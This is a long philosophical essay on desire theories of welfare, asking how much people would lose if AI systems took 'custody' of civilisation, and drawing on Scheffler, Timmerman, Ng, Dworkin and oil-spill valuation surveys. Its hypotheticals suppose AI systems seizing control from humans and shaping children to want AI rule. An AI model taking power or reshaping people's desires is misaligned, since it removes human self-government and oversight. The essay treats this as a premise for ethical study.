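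Christoph Fehige defends *antifrustrationism*, the view that frustrated desires are bad but having a satisfied desire is no better than not having the desire at all. On this view, Dina loses nothing, because a satisfied desire for human control would have left her no better off than having no such desire. Ben loses only 50. But the view also implies that a life in which every desire was satisfied would be no better than never having been born, and that a life with a single frustrated desire would be worse than never having been born. Few people will accept such a pessimistic view to avoid a puzzle about new desires.

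A theorist could instead exclude desires that have the wrong kind of cause. On this view, AI systems might not be able to compensate Dina by implanting a love of AI rule, but the woman would also gain nothing from the book she now wants. Dina could still be harmed, since her desire for human control could have come from an ordinary upbringing.

Dietz considers a proposal that makes benefits relative to the person judging them. Satisfying a new desire does not count as a benefit from the point of view of whoever is deciding whether to create it, but it does from everyone else's. If AI systems decided what children like Dina would grow up to want, they could ignore the satisfied desires they might have created, while a bystander would have to count them. Dietz rejects the proposal because how well a person's life goes should not depend on who is judging it.

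Since the reactive view is so hard to defend, a desire theorist has good reason to accept the proactive view. On that view, Dina's loss depends on what she would have wanted and on what custody leads her to want instead.

| What Dina would have wanted if humans had kept control | What custody leads her to want | Loss from custody |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular about who governs | Nothing in particular about who governs | 0 |
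| Human control, with a strength of 50 | Nothing in its place | 50 |
| Human control, with a strength of 50 | Other things she gets, with a combined strength of 50 | 0 |
| Human control, with a strength of 50 | AI rule, with a strength of 80 | −30 (a gain) |

So people born under custody can be worse off even if they never miss human control, but AI systems could make up the whole loss by giving them a new passion for gardening. The systems could also harm Dina by teaching her to want self-government, because custody would then frustrate a strong desire, so it would be better for her welfare if they left self-government out of her education.

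Critics who think that custody wrongs Dina will find these results perverse. A theorist could use fittingness to avoid some of them, by giving a satisfied desire for self-government more weight than a satisfied desire to garden. But this assumes that self-government is more worth wanting than gardening, whatever Dina thinks, and people who accept that could object to custody without a desire theory.

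Dietz suggests another reply, which is that people can have reasons to respect someone's autonomy that do not come from that person's welfare. AI systems that shaped a generation to be content with AI rule might seriously wrong those people, even if every one of them had a better life as a result.

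## When a person's own projects depend on humanity's future

If only desires about one's own life count, Ben loses nothing directly when human control ends. But humanity's future might still affect his welfare through his work. Suppose he is a cancer researcher and wants his research to lead to a cure. This desire is about what he does with his life, so it counts under both Parfit's Success Theory and a rule that counts only aims. If nobody is left to cure, he will have failed at something that matters to him.

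As Kauppinen points out in *Flourishing and Finitude*, nobody would work hard to clear a field for herself if she knew that she would not live to use it. Scheffler (2012) similarly argues in *The Afterlife* that many projects matter to people only because they expect humanity to survive after them.

### A world with no successors

Scheffler asks you to imagine that you will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after your death. He thinks few people would be indifferent to this, even though they would already be dead. Part of their horror would be for loved ones who would die too soon, so he adds a case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* in which nobody dies early. In the novel, no birth has been recorded for more than twenty-five years. Everyone alive can reach old age, but no one will be born after them.

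James's characters become listless and depressed, and many lose interest even in sex. Scheffler does not insist on every detail, but his *afterlife conjecture* is that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them, and become emotionally detached from them. By "afterlife" he means the lives of other people after one's own death.

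He thinks projects are especially vulnerable if success may be a long way off, or if their value lies in benefiting many people over a long period. Cancer research has both features. Much political activism has at least one, as do many efforts to improve institutions or protect the environment. People who want to preserve a tradition or help their nation to flourish would know that they were bound to fail. The effect on novels and scholarship is less clear, since they would still have readers for a few decades. Relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever, friendship would probably keep much of its importance, and a game of Monopoly would have as much point as before.

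People now work happily toward goals that they do not expect anyone to reach in their lifetimes. Scheffler finds this more remarkable than the fact that they would give up on unreachable goals. Cancer researchers carry on despite knowing that they will die, but he thinks many would stop if they knew that everyone else would soon die too.

The conjecture is a prediction about how people would react, and Scheffler supports it with a novel and his own judgement. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, argues that philosophers should turn to social science for evidence about how people value future generations. Hiller also questions Scheffler's further claim that, in some respects, the existence of future strangers matters more to people than their own survival. In James's novel, the present generation dies out and nobody replaces it, so readers may be reacting to both of these things together.

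### Losing heart and failing

Scheffler distinguishes the conjecture, which is about people's attitudes, from two other claims: that many projects really would be less valuable without a human future, and that people would no longer be justified in caring about them. He argues that most people implicitly accept both. Suppose a powerful being offers to end the despair of the infertile world, either by restoring humanity's future or by giving everyone a drug that makes them falsely believe in one. Few people would think the drug was just as good, since it would only make their projects seem worthwhile.

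The difference between losing interest in a project and failing at it matters more to a desire theorist. Either can happen without the other. Suppose humanity is about to die out and nobody knows. Ben continues his research as cheerfully as ever, but no patients will benefit from it. Suppose instead that everyone wrongly believes humanity is infertile. Ben gives up in despair, although his research would have led to a cure.

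If Ben's desire for his research to succeed has a strength of 40, secret extinction lowers his welfare by 80, because he has a frustrated desire instead of a satisfied one. This assumes that a failure can harm him without his knowing about it. The false alarm lowers his welfare by less, because if he stops wanting the research to succeed, he loses the 40 from a satisfied desire but has no frustrated one. His despair is a further loss. *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures* (Masny 2025) mentions despair, along with pain and early death, as a harm that a final generation might suffer.

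A project might also lose its value even if it doesn't fail and people remain interested in it. Scheffler imagines a historian who plans to research Bulgarian military history but loses confidence in the value of this work when he hears that humanity will end. Scheffler is tempted to say that the historian has discovered something about how much the value of his work depends on being part of an ongoing human history. But if the historian kept his enthusiasm and finished his book, a simple desire theory would imply that he had lost nothing. To count this as a loss for him, a desire theorist would have to give more weight to desires for worthwhile things.

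### Would people's lives be worse overall?

Scheffler later published his lectures as *Death and the Afterlife*, with replies by other philosophers. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Susan Wolf agrees that the news would be disorienting at first, but sees no good reason why people should not eventually "snap out of it". They would still have time to create beautiful things, gain wisdom and help one another. Altshuler's *Bootstrapping the Afterlife* quotes Harry Frankfurt, who thinks an artist could find it "enormously satisfying" to produce a marvellous painting even if nobody would be around for long to admire it.

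Altshuler replies that people can value philosophy or painting without seeing any point in producing more of it. He imagines Frankfurt alone on an island with a quill and a scroll, knowing that the sea will cover the island soon after his death, and doubts that Frankfurt would bother to write a response to Scheffler. But the island has no readers, as Altshuler recognises, so the example shows at most that writers need some audience, and in an infertile world they would still have one for decades.

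In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Timmerman shows how little some projects depend on the future. Alice is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, the organisers allow no photographs, and the guests will not discuss it with anyone else. While carving, she learns that humanity is infertile. The same people will still see the sculpture and enjoy it just as much. Scheffler's view suggests that Alice would think her work less valuable because the tradition of sculpture will die out, but Timmerman thinks this reaction would be misguided.

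Timmerman accepts that extinction would undermine projects like cancer research, but he argues that other projects could make up for the loss if society did not collapse and people had many years left to live. Most jobs serve people who are already alive. New kinds of work would appear, such as counselling the despairing, and people would no longer need to make sacrifices for later generations, such as saving resources. Above all, there would still be plenty of worthwhile things to do. A cancer researcher makes at most a small contribution to a distant cure, and someone else would probably have filled the post. If the researcher worked against global poverty instead, they might save hundreds of lives.

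This argument shows only that a final generation *could* live as well as it had expected to. It is more convincing for a young researcher than for one about to retire, who would have little time to begin again. A desire theorist would add that taking up new work does not by itself remove the old desire. If Ben still wants his research to succeed, the new work has to bring him enough satisfaction to outweigh the frustration of that desire.

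Timmerman also argues that people can reasonably lament something that harms nobody. Suppose astronomers expect intelligent life to appear on another planet and thrive there for hundreds of millions of years, but then discover that a black hole will destroy the planet first. Nobody is worse off, yet it would be wrong to be indifferent, because the universe will contain much less good than people had reason to expect. People can also have reason to regret losing something they had built their lives around, even if what replaces it is just as good for them. Timmerman describes a family who study art for years before a trip to the Louvre, which burns down the night before their visit. They spend their holiday cycling and sightseeing instead, and enjoy it more than they would have enjoyed the museum. They are better off overall, but they can still be sorry they never saw the paintings.

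Ben's attitude to custody may be similar. He can be right to lament the end of human self-government even if an own-life theorist is right that it does not make his life worse. His grief is therefore only weak evidence that it does. Metz (2016) argues in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race* that people's attachment to humanity's future, not their contribution to it, explains why its end would matter for the meaning of their lives. That would apply to Ben, who is attached to human control but has done nothing for it. However, a life can lose meaning without becoming worse for the person who lives it, unless meaning is part of welfare or the person wants a meaningful life.

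### What later people can do for earlier ones

In *Future Generations*, O'Neill (1993) uses examples from science to argue that the success of one generation depends on later ones. Philosophers often assume that people can benefit or harm later generations, but that later generations can do nothing for them. O'Neill illustrates this assumption with Joseph Addison's story of an old college fellow who grumbled, "I would fain see Posterity do something for us," when his colleagues pressed him to help their successors.

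The mathematician William Rowan Hamilton spent much of the last two decades of his life on quaternions, a system of four-part numbers he discovered in 1843. By the early twentieth century most physicists had abandoned them for vectors, and his devotion to them looked like a mistake. Engineers now use quaternions to calculate the rotation of spacecraft and of objects in computer graphics. These uses came a century after Hamilton's death, but other people's work still made his own more successful.

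Later people can also do what someone asked of them. In *A Partnership for the Ages*, Dees (2023) mentions that David Hume wanted Adam Smith to publish his *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion* posthumously. Smith never did, but Hume had foreseen this and arranged for his nephew to publish it instead. Dees borrows the term *life-transcending interests* for interests that extend beyond a person's lifespan. People who doubt that anything can harm the dead can still agree that Hume's plan succeeded because of what his nephew did.

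So a project may depend on more than whether people exist in the future. Hamilton needed people who understood mathematics, and Hume needed someone who was willing and free to publish a controversial book. Other projects depend on later people having political power.

### Which projects survive custody

Under custody, people go on having children, so many of Scheffler's reasons for fearing extinction do not apply. How many still apply depends partly on what a person values. Scheffler takes people's horror at extinction as evidence that they care about more than experiences. Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, replies that people who valued only experiences could be just as horrified, out of sympathy for the last generation. Its members would see their projects collapse and might die without experiences that would have made their lives better. Someone who cares about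 the future only out of such sympathy has good reason to want humanity to continue but much less reason to object to custody, because people under custody live comfortably.

A reviewer of Scheffler's book in Boston Review puts more weight on the quality of the future. The reviewer would find it at least as demoralising for humans to survive as "fully pacified fodder for the hungry aliens" as for humanity to end. But the reviewer hopes that the value of people's lives today does not depend on later people living valuable lives. If it did, the last generation's lives would have no value, so neither would the lives of the generation before, and so on back to the first humans. The reviewer compares this to a Ponzi scheme, and argues that the joys of food, music and friendship are worth having whatever comes later. People under custody can have all these joys, so the reviewer's fear does not apply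 to their future.

Projects that need only future people should therefore survive custody. Ben's research needs patients, and there will be as many under custody as under retained control. AI systems might find a cure before he does, but they could also do so while humans governed, so custody would not be responsible for that loss. A novelist would still have readers. But someone who writes a pamphlet to change how people vote needs readers who can act on it. People under custody could admire the argument but not use it to change civilisation's course.

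Some projects, such as passing on a craft, a religion or a way of doing science, need people who will learn the tradition and care about it. People under custody are free to do so, but they may lose interest. O'Neill was already worried in 1993 that science was becoming a set of techniques that required skill but no longer aimed at a true description of reality. If people under custody left research to AI systems and used the results without understanding them, a physicist who had hoped to pass on an understanding of nature would have failed.

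That could also happen under retained control, if people were equally content to leave the thinking to machines. Custody would be the cause only if losing power made people less interested in what they were still free to do. Historical evidence suggests that it need not have this effect. For most of history, most people had no share in government, yet they built cathedrals, kept languages alive and taught their trades to their children. Jane Austen wrote her novels without ever having a vote. But other humans governed these people's societies, so the evidence is not conclusive.

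Custody does the most damage to projects that need humans to make decisions. Suppose Ana helps write a constitution because she wants people to govern themselves. She needs later citizens to hold elections, argue over the text and amend it. AI systems could keep every clause in force for a thousand years without giving her what she wanted. Dees quotes Thomas Jefferson's view that each generation is like "a distinct nation", which earlier generations have no right to bind. If Ana agrees, she could regard her work as a success even if later citizens replaced her constitution with a better one. But if she wanted only to protect freedom of religion, AI systems that protected it would fulfil her aim.

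How soon custody comes also matters. Scheffler observes that, to care about their projects, people need humanity to last only for a long and indefinite time after their deaths, not for ever. The same seems true of constitutions. If Ana's constitution lasted five centuries before AI systems took over, few people would call it a failure, but many would if it lasted only five years.

Timmerman's argument about replacement projects also applies to Ana, though less well. She could take up boat-building or write the history of self-government. But she could have done either if humanity had retained control, so the new project reduces her loss only if she would not have pursued it, or something as good, in that case. That is possible, just as the family went cycling only because the Louvre was closed. But after decades of work on one cause, she may have neither the time nor the wish to find another.

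### Must the successors be human?

In an infertile world, the youngest people would have nobody to look after them in old age. Scheffler considers whether this explains the horror people would feel at humanity's end, and imagines robots that could care for them. He finds it unbelievable that people would then face the end calmly. In *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values*, Blumenthal-Barby asks how much our successors could differ from humanity and still console us.

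The robots in Scheffler's example provide care, but nothing suggests that they would read novels or continue anyone's research. More capable AI systems might do both. Scheffler asks whether a new species of nonhuman persons could restore people's confidence in their projects. He thinks it might offer some consolation, depending on what the species was like and how its history related to ours, but he doubts that people would find it as good as humanity's survival. AI systems that had learned from human writing would at least have closer ties to human history than a species that appeared from nowhere.

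The answer probably varies with the project. A cure for a human disease needs human patients. A mathematician might be satisfied if AI successors understood her theorem and built on it, and a novelist might be partly satisfied if they could appreciate a novel. Whether these successors recognise what earlier people were trying to do and value similar things seems to matter more than whether they are human. But no AI system can replace the citizens Ana had in mind, since she wanted *humans* to decide.

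Human successors may not be enough either. Scheffler points out that if people want successors who share their values, humans without those values would not help. Dina and her contemporaries are human but do not care about self-government. Even if AI systems gave power back to them, they might not want it, in which case Ana's project would fail again.

### Custody compared with extinction

The table compares custody with an infertile world in which everyone is equally comfortable. In both cases, the change comes soon after the person finishes their work. The comparison assumes that no AI systems succeed humanity after extinction.

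| Project | What it needs from the future | If humanity dies out | Under custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ice sculpture for one night | Nothing beyond that night | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| A cure for cancer | Patients over many years | Mostly fails | Can succeed |
| A novel meant to last | Readers | Fails | Can succeed |
| Keeping a craft or religion alive | People who learn it and care about it | Fails | Can succeed if people stay interested |
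| Founding a constitution for self-government | Humans who govern by it | Fails | Fails |
| Making sure that AI systems never rule people | No people under AI rule | Succeeds, in a grim way | Fails |

Nearly every project that custody spoils would also fail if humanity died out, because no one would be left to govern themselves. The exception, in the last row, is an aim that requires only that something never happen to anyone. Many other projects would fail if humanity died out but not under custody, including most medical research and most attempts to pass on a craft, a religion or a body of knowledge.

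If AI systems could serve as successors, extinction would spoil fewer of these projects. Custody would spoil just as many, because it spoils those that only human decisions can fulfil. Few people have such a project. Judges, legislators and campaigners may have one, but most people's work would go on much as before under custody. Ben's cancer research would give him a personal stake in humanity's survival, but not in its control of civilisation.

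## Working out the verdict, for one person and for many

Once a theorist has settled which desires count and which requirements to place on knowledge and timing, the loss from custody can be calculated. The numbers below are invented to illustrate how these choices combine, and are not estimates of how much anyone wants human control.

### Scoring the four people

Everyday life is equally good in both futures, so it doesn't affect the size of the loss from custody, but including it shows how large that loss is compared with everything else a person wants. Suppose that on a typical day each of the four people has everyday desires, such as those about food, health, friends and work, with a combined strength of 90. In both futures, desires with a combined strength of 80 are satisfied and the other 10 are frustrated, so everyday life adds 80 − 10 = 70 to each person's welfare.

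Ana, Ben and Chen also each want humans to retain control, and each desire has a strength of 20. If it counts in full, each person has a welfare of 70 + 20 = 90 under retained control and 70 − 20 = 50 under custody, a loss of 40. If it doesn't count, each has a welfare of 70 in both futures and loses nothing.

Lukas's sum works for any part of a life, but a day is a better period to score than a year. A year contains hundreds of separate desires for dinner and perhaps only one lasting desire for human control. If each desire counted once, human control would look trivial merely because people never stop wanting it.

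To keep the table simple, suppose that Ana wants her own work to keep humans in charge, and that 5 of her 20 is for her own sake and the other 15 is for the sake of others. The table gives each person's loss from custody.

| Which desires count | Ana | Ben | Chen | Dina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every desire | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Informed desires | 40 | 40, or 10 if most of his desire rests on false fears | 40 | 0 |
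| Desires about one's own life (Parfit's Success Theory) | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Desires about one's own life (Overvold's test) | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Aims | 40 | 0 | 0, or up to 40 if citizenship is an aim of hers | 0 |
| Things wanted for one's own sake | 10 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

If 15 of Ben's 20 comes from a mistaken fear that AI rulers would mistreat later generations, full information would remove that part of his desire and leave 5, so his loss falls to 10. Ana's loss is also 10 under the rule Barrett defends, because only the 5 she wants for her own sake counts.

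Knowledge and timing can change these figures. If custody is hidden and unnoticed frustration is neutral, someone whose desire counts in full loses 20, going from 90 to 70. Dina loses 20 if she would have wanted human control with a strength of 20 had humans kept it, and if gaining a new satisfied desire benefits a person, as on Dietz's proactive view. If either condition fails, she loses nothing.

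### How much comfort would make up for the loss?

So far the comforts have been equal. In reality, AI systems might provide better medicine or more leisure than humans would manage by themselves. Let *s* be the strength of a person's desire for human control, *w* the share of it that counts, from 0 to 1, and *G* the welfare the person gets from the extra comforts. Then:

welfare under retained control = 70 + *ws*

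welfare under custody = 70 + *G* − *ws*

Custody is better for the person when *G* is greater than 2*ws*. If aims count, all of Ana's desire counts (*w* = 1), so the extra comforts must be worth more than 40 to her. If only what she wants for her own sake counts, *w* is a quarter, and the comforts need only be worth more than 10.

The factor is 2 because a satisfied desire becomes a frustrated one. If unnoticed frustration is neutral, the extra comforts under hidden custody need only exceed *ws*.

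The same calculation applies to comforts. Suppose Ana has a bad back, and her desire to be free of the pain has a strength of 8. A cure would add 16 to her welfare, because the desire would go from frustrated (−8) to satisfied (+8). That is enough to make custody better for her on Barrett's rule, but far too little if aims count.

The AI systems also could not easily offer her much more. The frustrated desires in her everyday life have a combined strength of 10, so satisfying all of them would add only 20. To get beyond 40, the systems would have to give her new desires and satisfy them. If people gain nothing from new satisfied desires, no amount of comfort could make up for a loss of 40. The better someone's life already is, the less the systems can offer in exchange for human control.

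How much this matters depends on how strongly the person wants human control. The next table varies the strength of that desire and keeps everyday life at 70.

| Strength of the desire | Welfare under retained control | Welfare under custody | Loss if the desire counts | Loss if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72 | 68 | 4 | 0 |
| 20 | 90 | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| 60 | 130 | 10 | 120 | 0 |

For someone with a desire of strength 2, the choice of scope rule hardly matters. Custody can lower their welfare by at most 4, while curing a mild ache that they wanted gone with a strength of 3 would raise it by 6. For someone with a desire of strength 60, the choice determines whether custody makes no difference to their welfare or removes nearly all the good in their life. If the extra comforts are worth more than 2*s*, custody is better for the person whichever desires count.

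### Measuring the strength of a desire

The strength of a real desire is hard to measure, even though it is easy to stipulate a figure such as 20. People can say how much they want something, but one person's "extremely important" may be another's "fairly important". Their choices are a better guide in some ways, since choosing one thing means giving up something else. But judging by choices would miss a strong desire like Ben's, on which he has never acted, and could overstate the desire of someone who acts only from duty.

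Economists often measure preferences with gambles, using a method from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose Chen has a bad back too. She can have human control and keep the bad back, or toss a coin. Heads gives her human control and a cure, and tails gives her custody and no cure. If she finds the two options equally attractive, then moving from custody to human control is worth as much to her as the cure. With enough such gambles, an economist could put everything Chen wants on one scale.

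Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the resulting numbers describe how people choose under risk, and that nobody has shown they measure well-being. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies that "well-being" never had a precise quantitative meaning independent of such numbers. Even if Greaves is right, the gambles a person accepts show only how much that person prefers one outcome to another. Ben might accept the same gambles as Chen, for the sake of people not yet born. An economist could use those gambles to estimate *s*, but would still need a scope rule to find *w*.

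Comparing strengths between people is harder. Suppose we doubled every number in Chen's life, so that she had 180 under retained control and 100 under custody. She would make the same choices, and the number for the comforts needed to compensate her would double too, so the verdict for her would not change. But her loss would be 80 instead of 40, so it would count twice as much when added to other people's losses. Her choices don't show which set of numbers is right.

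The economist John Harsanyi proposed a way to make such comparisons. In the version Gandjour (2024) describes, an impartial and rational observer has an equal chance of being any member of society, and has preferences about whose position to occupy. Harsanyi called these *extended preferences* because they cover being other people, with those people's tastes. If the observer would rather be Chen under custody than Ben under custody, that is evidence that Chen is better off.

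Adler, a legal scholar at Duke University, revises the proposal because he thinks it ignores the limits of personal identity. The observer can't fully imagine being in some people's place, because they have features the observer could not acquire without becoming someone else. For example, a lifelong campaigner may be unable to become as indifferent to politics as Dina and still be the same person. Connie Rosati similarly doubts that one adviser could appreciate very different lives, but here the lives belong to different people.

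### Adding up a population

Suppose, though, that the numbers are comparable and that a population of 100 has 5 people like Ana, 35 like Ben, 20 like Chen and 40 like Dina. A utilitarian, who judges outcomes by their total welfare, would add up everyone's losses. The table's row for informed desires assumes that false fears explain most of what people like Ben want, and its row for aims assumes that citizenship is not an aim for people like Chen.

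| Which desires count | Total loss from custody | Extra comforts per person that would make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| Every desire | 2,400 | 24 |
| Informed desires | 1,350 | 13.5 |
| Desires about one's own life (Parfit) | 1,000 | 10 |
| Aims | 200 | 2 |
| Things wanted for one's own sake | 850 | 8.5 |

If custody gave everyone extra comforts worth 15, total welfare would fall under the rule that counts every desire and rise under each of the other rules. Under most of those other rules, people like Chen would still be worse off by 25 each, but the gains to everyone else would outweigh their losses. Someone who cares about fairness may think total welfare is the wrong measure.

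Dina's case could matter more in a population than it did for one person. If people benefit from gaining new desires that are satisfied, and all 40 people like Dina would have wanted human control with a strength of 20 if humans had kept it, each row of the table rises by 800. People like Dina could then be the largest group of losers, even though they have no complaint.

### Counting the same interest twice

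When every desire counts, people like Ben, who want human control for the sake of later generations, account for 1,400 of the total loss of 2,400. If the total also includes the welfare of those later generations, it seems to count their interests twice, once in their own welfare and again in the welfare of people like Ben.

Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, illustrates the problem with two people. Ng uses "welfare" to mean happiness, and "utility" to mean the value that a person's preferences give to an outcome. The first person cares only about his own welfare. The second also cares about the first person's welfare, half as much as her own, so her utility is her own welfare plus half of his.

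| Outcome | Welfare of first person | Welfare of second person | Total welfare | Utility of first person | Utility of second person | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| y | 6 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 11 |

Outcome x contains more welfare, but y has the higher total utility. This is only because the total counts the first person's welfare one and a half times and the second person's once. Ng thinks society should choose x. The second person's concern for the first is admirable, but we don't need to add it to a total that already gives the first person's welfare full weight.

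Ng does count some of what people feel about each other. Suppose one of two people must die, and they are alike except that one has many relatives who love her and the other has no close friends. Most people would hope that the first survives, because her death would cause more suffering. Counting the relatives' grief isn't double counting, since the grief is their own. Ng calls this effect "minding" and distinguishes it from "concerning", which is caring about others in a way that doesn't affect one's own happiness. So if custody made Ben miserable, his misery would count toward the total, but his concern for later generations would not.

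Ng uses a thought experiment to argue that pure concern for others exists, against economists who say that people help others only because helping makes the helper happier. In it, the Devil makes you press one of two buttons. The first sends you to an island of bliss and everyone else to hell. The second sends you to a very slightly less blissful island and everyone else to a pleasant country. You will forget the present world as soon as you press, so you will never feel guilty. Most people would still press the second button, even though the first would make them a little happier.

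Harsanyi's position seems to have varied. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, quotes a passage in which Harsanyi includes concern for family, friends and even strangers among the "personal preferences" that a utilitarian should add up. But according to Ng, Harsanyi proposed in 1995 to leave out all external preferences, including altruistic ones.

The term "external preference" comes from Ronald Dworkin's *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). A personal preference is about the goods or opportunities a person enjoys themselves, and an external preference is about those that go to other people. In Dworkin's example, a white applicant might favour a law school that excludes black students because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. Dworkin argued that a utilitarian should count only personal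 preferences. Otherwise a person's prospects would depend partly on how much other people liked or respected them, and the theory would no longer treat everyone as equals.

By this standard, Ben's desire is external and Chen's is mostly personal, since she wants a certain standing for herself. But Chang points out that Dworkin never defines a "good". If getting what you want for other people were a good for you, every external preference would also be personal. Theories that count only desires about your own life face the same problem, because a desire about other people can be reworded as a desire about your own life.

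Critics rejected Dworkin's charge of double counting. H. L. A. Hart thought leaving out external preferences was a kind of "undercounting" that failed to respect the people who had them, and C. Edwin Baker called it "half counting". Chang agrees that the charge begs the question, because counting external preferences looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided they shouldn't count. Dworkin later explained that he had meant the phrase to summarise his argument, not to make it.

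Dworkin's fuller argument concerns political preferences. A Nazi wants the preferences of Jews to count for less. Dworkin argues that a utilitarian who believes everyone's preferences deserve equal weight must think this view false, and so can't treat it as one more preference to satisfy. Chang replies that there is no contradiction in thinking a view false and still counting the preferences of those who hold it. But he finds the result awkward, because the right policy would then depend on how popular various mistaken theories were. He also notes that Dworkin's argument would exclude every political preference that isn't utilitarian, however decent, including Ben's belief that people ought to run their own world.

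The critics are right that the answer depends on which theory of welfare one has already chosen. If Ben's concern for later generations is part of his own welfare, as the unrestricted theory implies, then human control would produce two benefits, one for them and one for him, and a total that includes both counts each of them once. Ng can call this double counting because he identifies welfare with happiness, which already excludes Ben's concern from Ben's welfare. An unrestricted theorist who agrees with Ng about the total has to say that society should ignore part of what is good for Ben. That is an odd position for a utilitarian, and it gives such a theorist a reason to adopt a scope rule.

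Ben wants human control, not simply for later generations to fare well. If later generations turn out like Chen, they will want it too, and his desire will repeat theirs. But if they have no such desire, like Dina, economists would call his concern *paternalistic*, because it is for something other than what they themselves prefer. McConnell (1997), in *Does Altruism Undermine Existence Value?*, finds that altruism has different implications for cost–benefit analysis depending on whether it is paternalistic. Leaving out Ben's desire on the grounds that it repeats other people's would make sense only if later generations turn out like Chen.

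It would also make sense only if the total includes later generations. When a government consults only people now alive, the interests of future people may affect the result only through concern like Ben's.

### Sympathy and its costs

Bergstrom (2004), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, shows that counting people's concern for each other can leave everyone worse off by their own standards. Alice and Bob share a home but keep separate budgets. For an extra $250 a month, they can rent a larger apartment with a study that Alice would use and a lounge that Bob would use. Each would pay $100 for their own room and, because they are fond of each other, another $50 for the other to have one. The benefits seem to add up to $300, which is more than the extra rent.

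But if they take the apartment and split the extra rent, Alice pays $125 for a study worth $100 to her, and Bob does the same for his lounge. Each loses $25, and because they care about each other, each is also worse off for the other's loss. The mistake was to count Alice's pleasure in Bob's lounge without counting her regret at what he pays for it.

The same mistake is possible with custody. Someone who cares how well later generations live should count the medicine and leisure they gain under AI rule as well as what they lose. If the gains are worth more to those generations than the losses, a purely altruistic person would favour custody for their sake. Ben would not, because he wants them to govern themselves even if they would be better off under AI rule.

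In Bergstrom's view, a project can safely be approved if its benefits exceed its costs when people count only their private interests, because it could make everyone better off if the costs were shared in the right way. But failing this test is not always a good reason to reject a project. Some projects that fail could still leave everyone better off in their own judgment, because people would willingly give up something for those they care about.

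Bergstrom cites a survey in Greensboro, North Carolina, in which people said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it only for themselves. According to Bergstrom, the economist Paul Milgrom argued in *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?* (1993) that analysts should add up only the private values. Several environmental economists found this hard to accept. One, Michael Hanemann, replied that a value people hold out of altruism is as legitimate as one they hold for any other reason.

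### What people would pay for things they never use

The dispute between Milgrom and Hanemann grew out of the Exxon Valdez oil spill. On 24 March 1989, the tanker ran aground in Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound. Most Americans had never been there and never would, but many cared about what happened to it. Economists call the value people place on such things *passive use value*, or existence value. This value doesn't show up in what people buy, so economists measure it with *contingent valuation*, a survey that asks what people would pay if they had the chance.

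Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003), in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, describe the survey they carried out for the state of Alaska and first reported to its attorney general in 1992. They spent 18 months developing it. Interviewers visited a random sample of American homes and interviewed 1,043 people, a response rate of 75.2 percent of eligible households. Each interview lasted about 40 minutes. The interviewer used maps and photographs to explain the damage, then described a programme in which two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound and prevent another such spill. Respondents said whether they would vote for the programme if it cost their household a one-time tax of $10, $30, $60 or $120.

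The researchers tried to avoid exaggerating the result. They showed no pictures of oiled birds, told people that no bird species was in danger of extinction, and treated "not sure" as a vote against. Interviewers also mentioned good reasons for voting no and later offered people a chance to change their minds.

Economists used a similar design after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010 and 134 million gallons of oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico. The programme in their survey would drill a relief well at the same time as each new well, so that a crew could stop a blowout in days. Some respondents read about a smaller set of injuries, including oiled marshes and dead birds, and others read about a larger set that added dolphins, corals and young turtles (Kiderra, 2017, *Economists Price BP Oil Spill Damage to Natural Resources at $17.2 Billion*).

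| | Exxon Valdez | Deepwater Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| People interviewed | 1,043 | 3,656 |
| One-time tax per household | $10 to $120 | $15 to $435 |
| Votes in favour at the lowest and highest tax | 67 and 34 percent | 58 and 28 percent, for the larger set of injuries |
| Lowest average payment consistent with the votes | $53.60 | $153, for the larger set of injuries |
| Published total for the country | $2.8 billion | $17.2 billion |

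The two totals are not directly comparable because the researchers calculated the first by multiplying the number of households by the median payment of about $30, but used the average payment of $153 for the second. Had they used the average of $53.60 for the first, the total would have been $4.87 billion.

Exxon settled with Alaska and the federal government for $1 billion, on top of more than $2 billion it had spent responding to the spill and restoring the area. The Coast Guard then set up an escort programme much like the one in the survey. Carson and colleagues report that one tanker later lost its steering and came within about 100 feet of the rocks before its escort pushed it away.

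### Do the payments measure welfare?

These surveys are good evidence that people will give up something for places they will never see. Fewer people voted for the programme as the tax rose, and in the Gulf survey more people voted to prevent the larger set of injuries than the smaller one at every level of tax. People would answer this way if they were weighing the damage against the cost. But adding the dolphins, corals and turtles raised the average payment only from $136 to $153, so the payments may be a crude guide to how much people care about each thing.

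The claim that people are worse off by the amount they would pay to prevent the damage goes a step further. Economists took that step when, as Heathwood describes, they stopped treating satisfied preferences as merely a sign of welfare and began treating them as welfare itself. Harsanyi held that, in deciding what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences." If every preference counts, paying to protect a distant coastline is as much a sign of welfare as paying for a meal.

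On a narrower theory, it depends on why people pay. *Assessing Damages from the Valdez Oil Spill*, in the magazine Resources, suggests that people may want to preserve places like the Sound for later generations, or out of a sense of stewardship. It adds that economists generally give such values the same standing as the value of using a place. But someone who pays for the sake of later generations is in Ben's position, and on Barrett's rule does not benefit when the programme works. The survey could therefore be entirely accurate about what Americans would pay and still greatly overstate how much worse off the spill made them.

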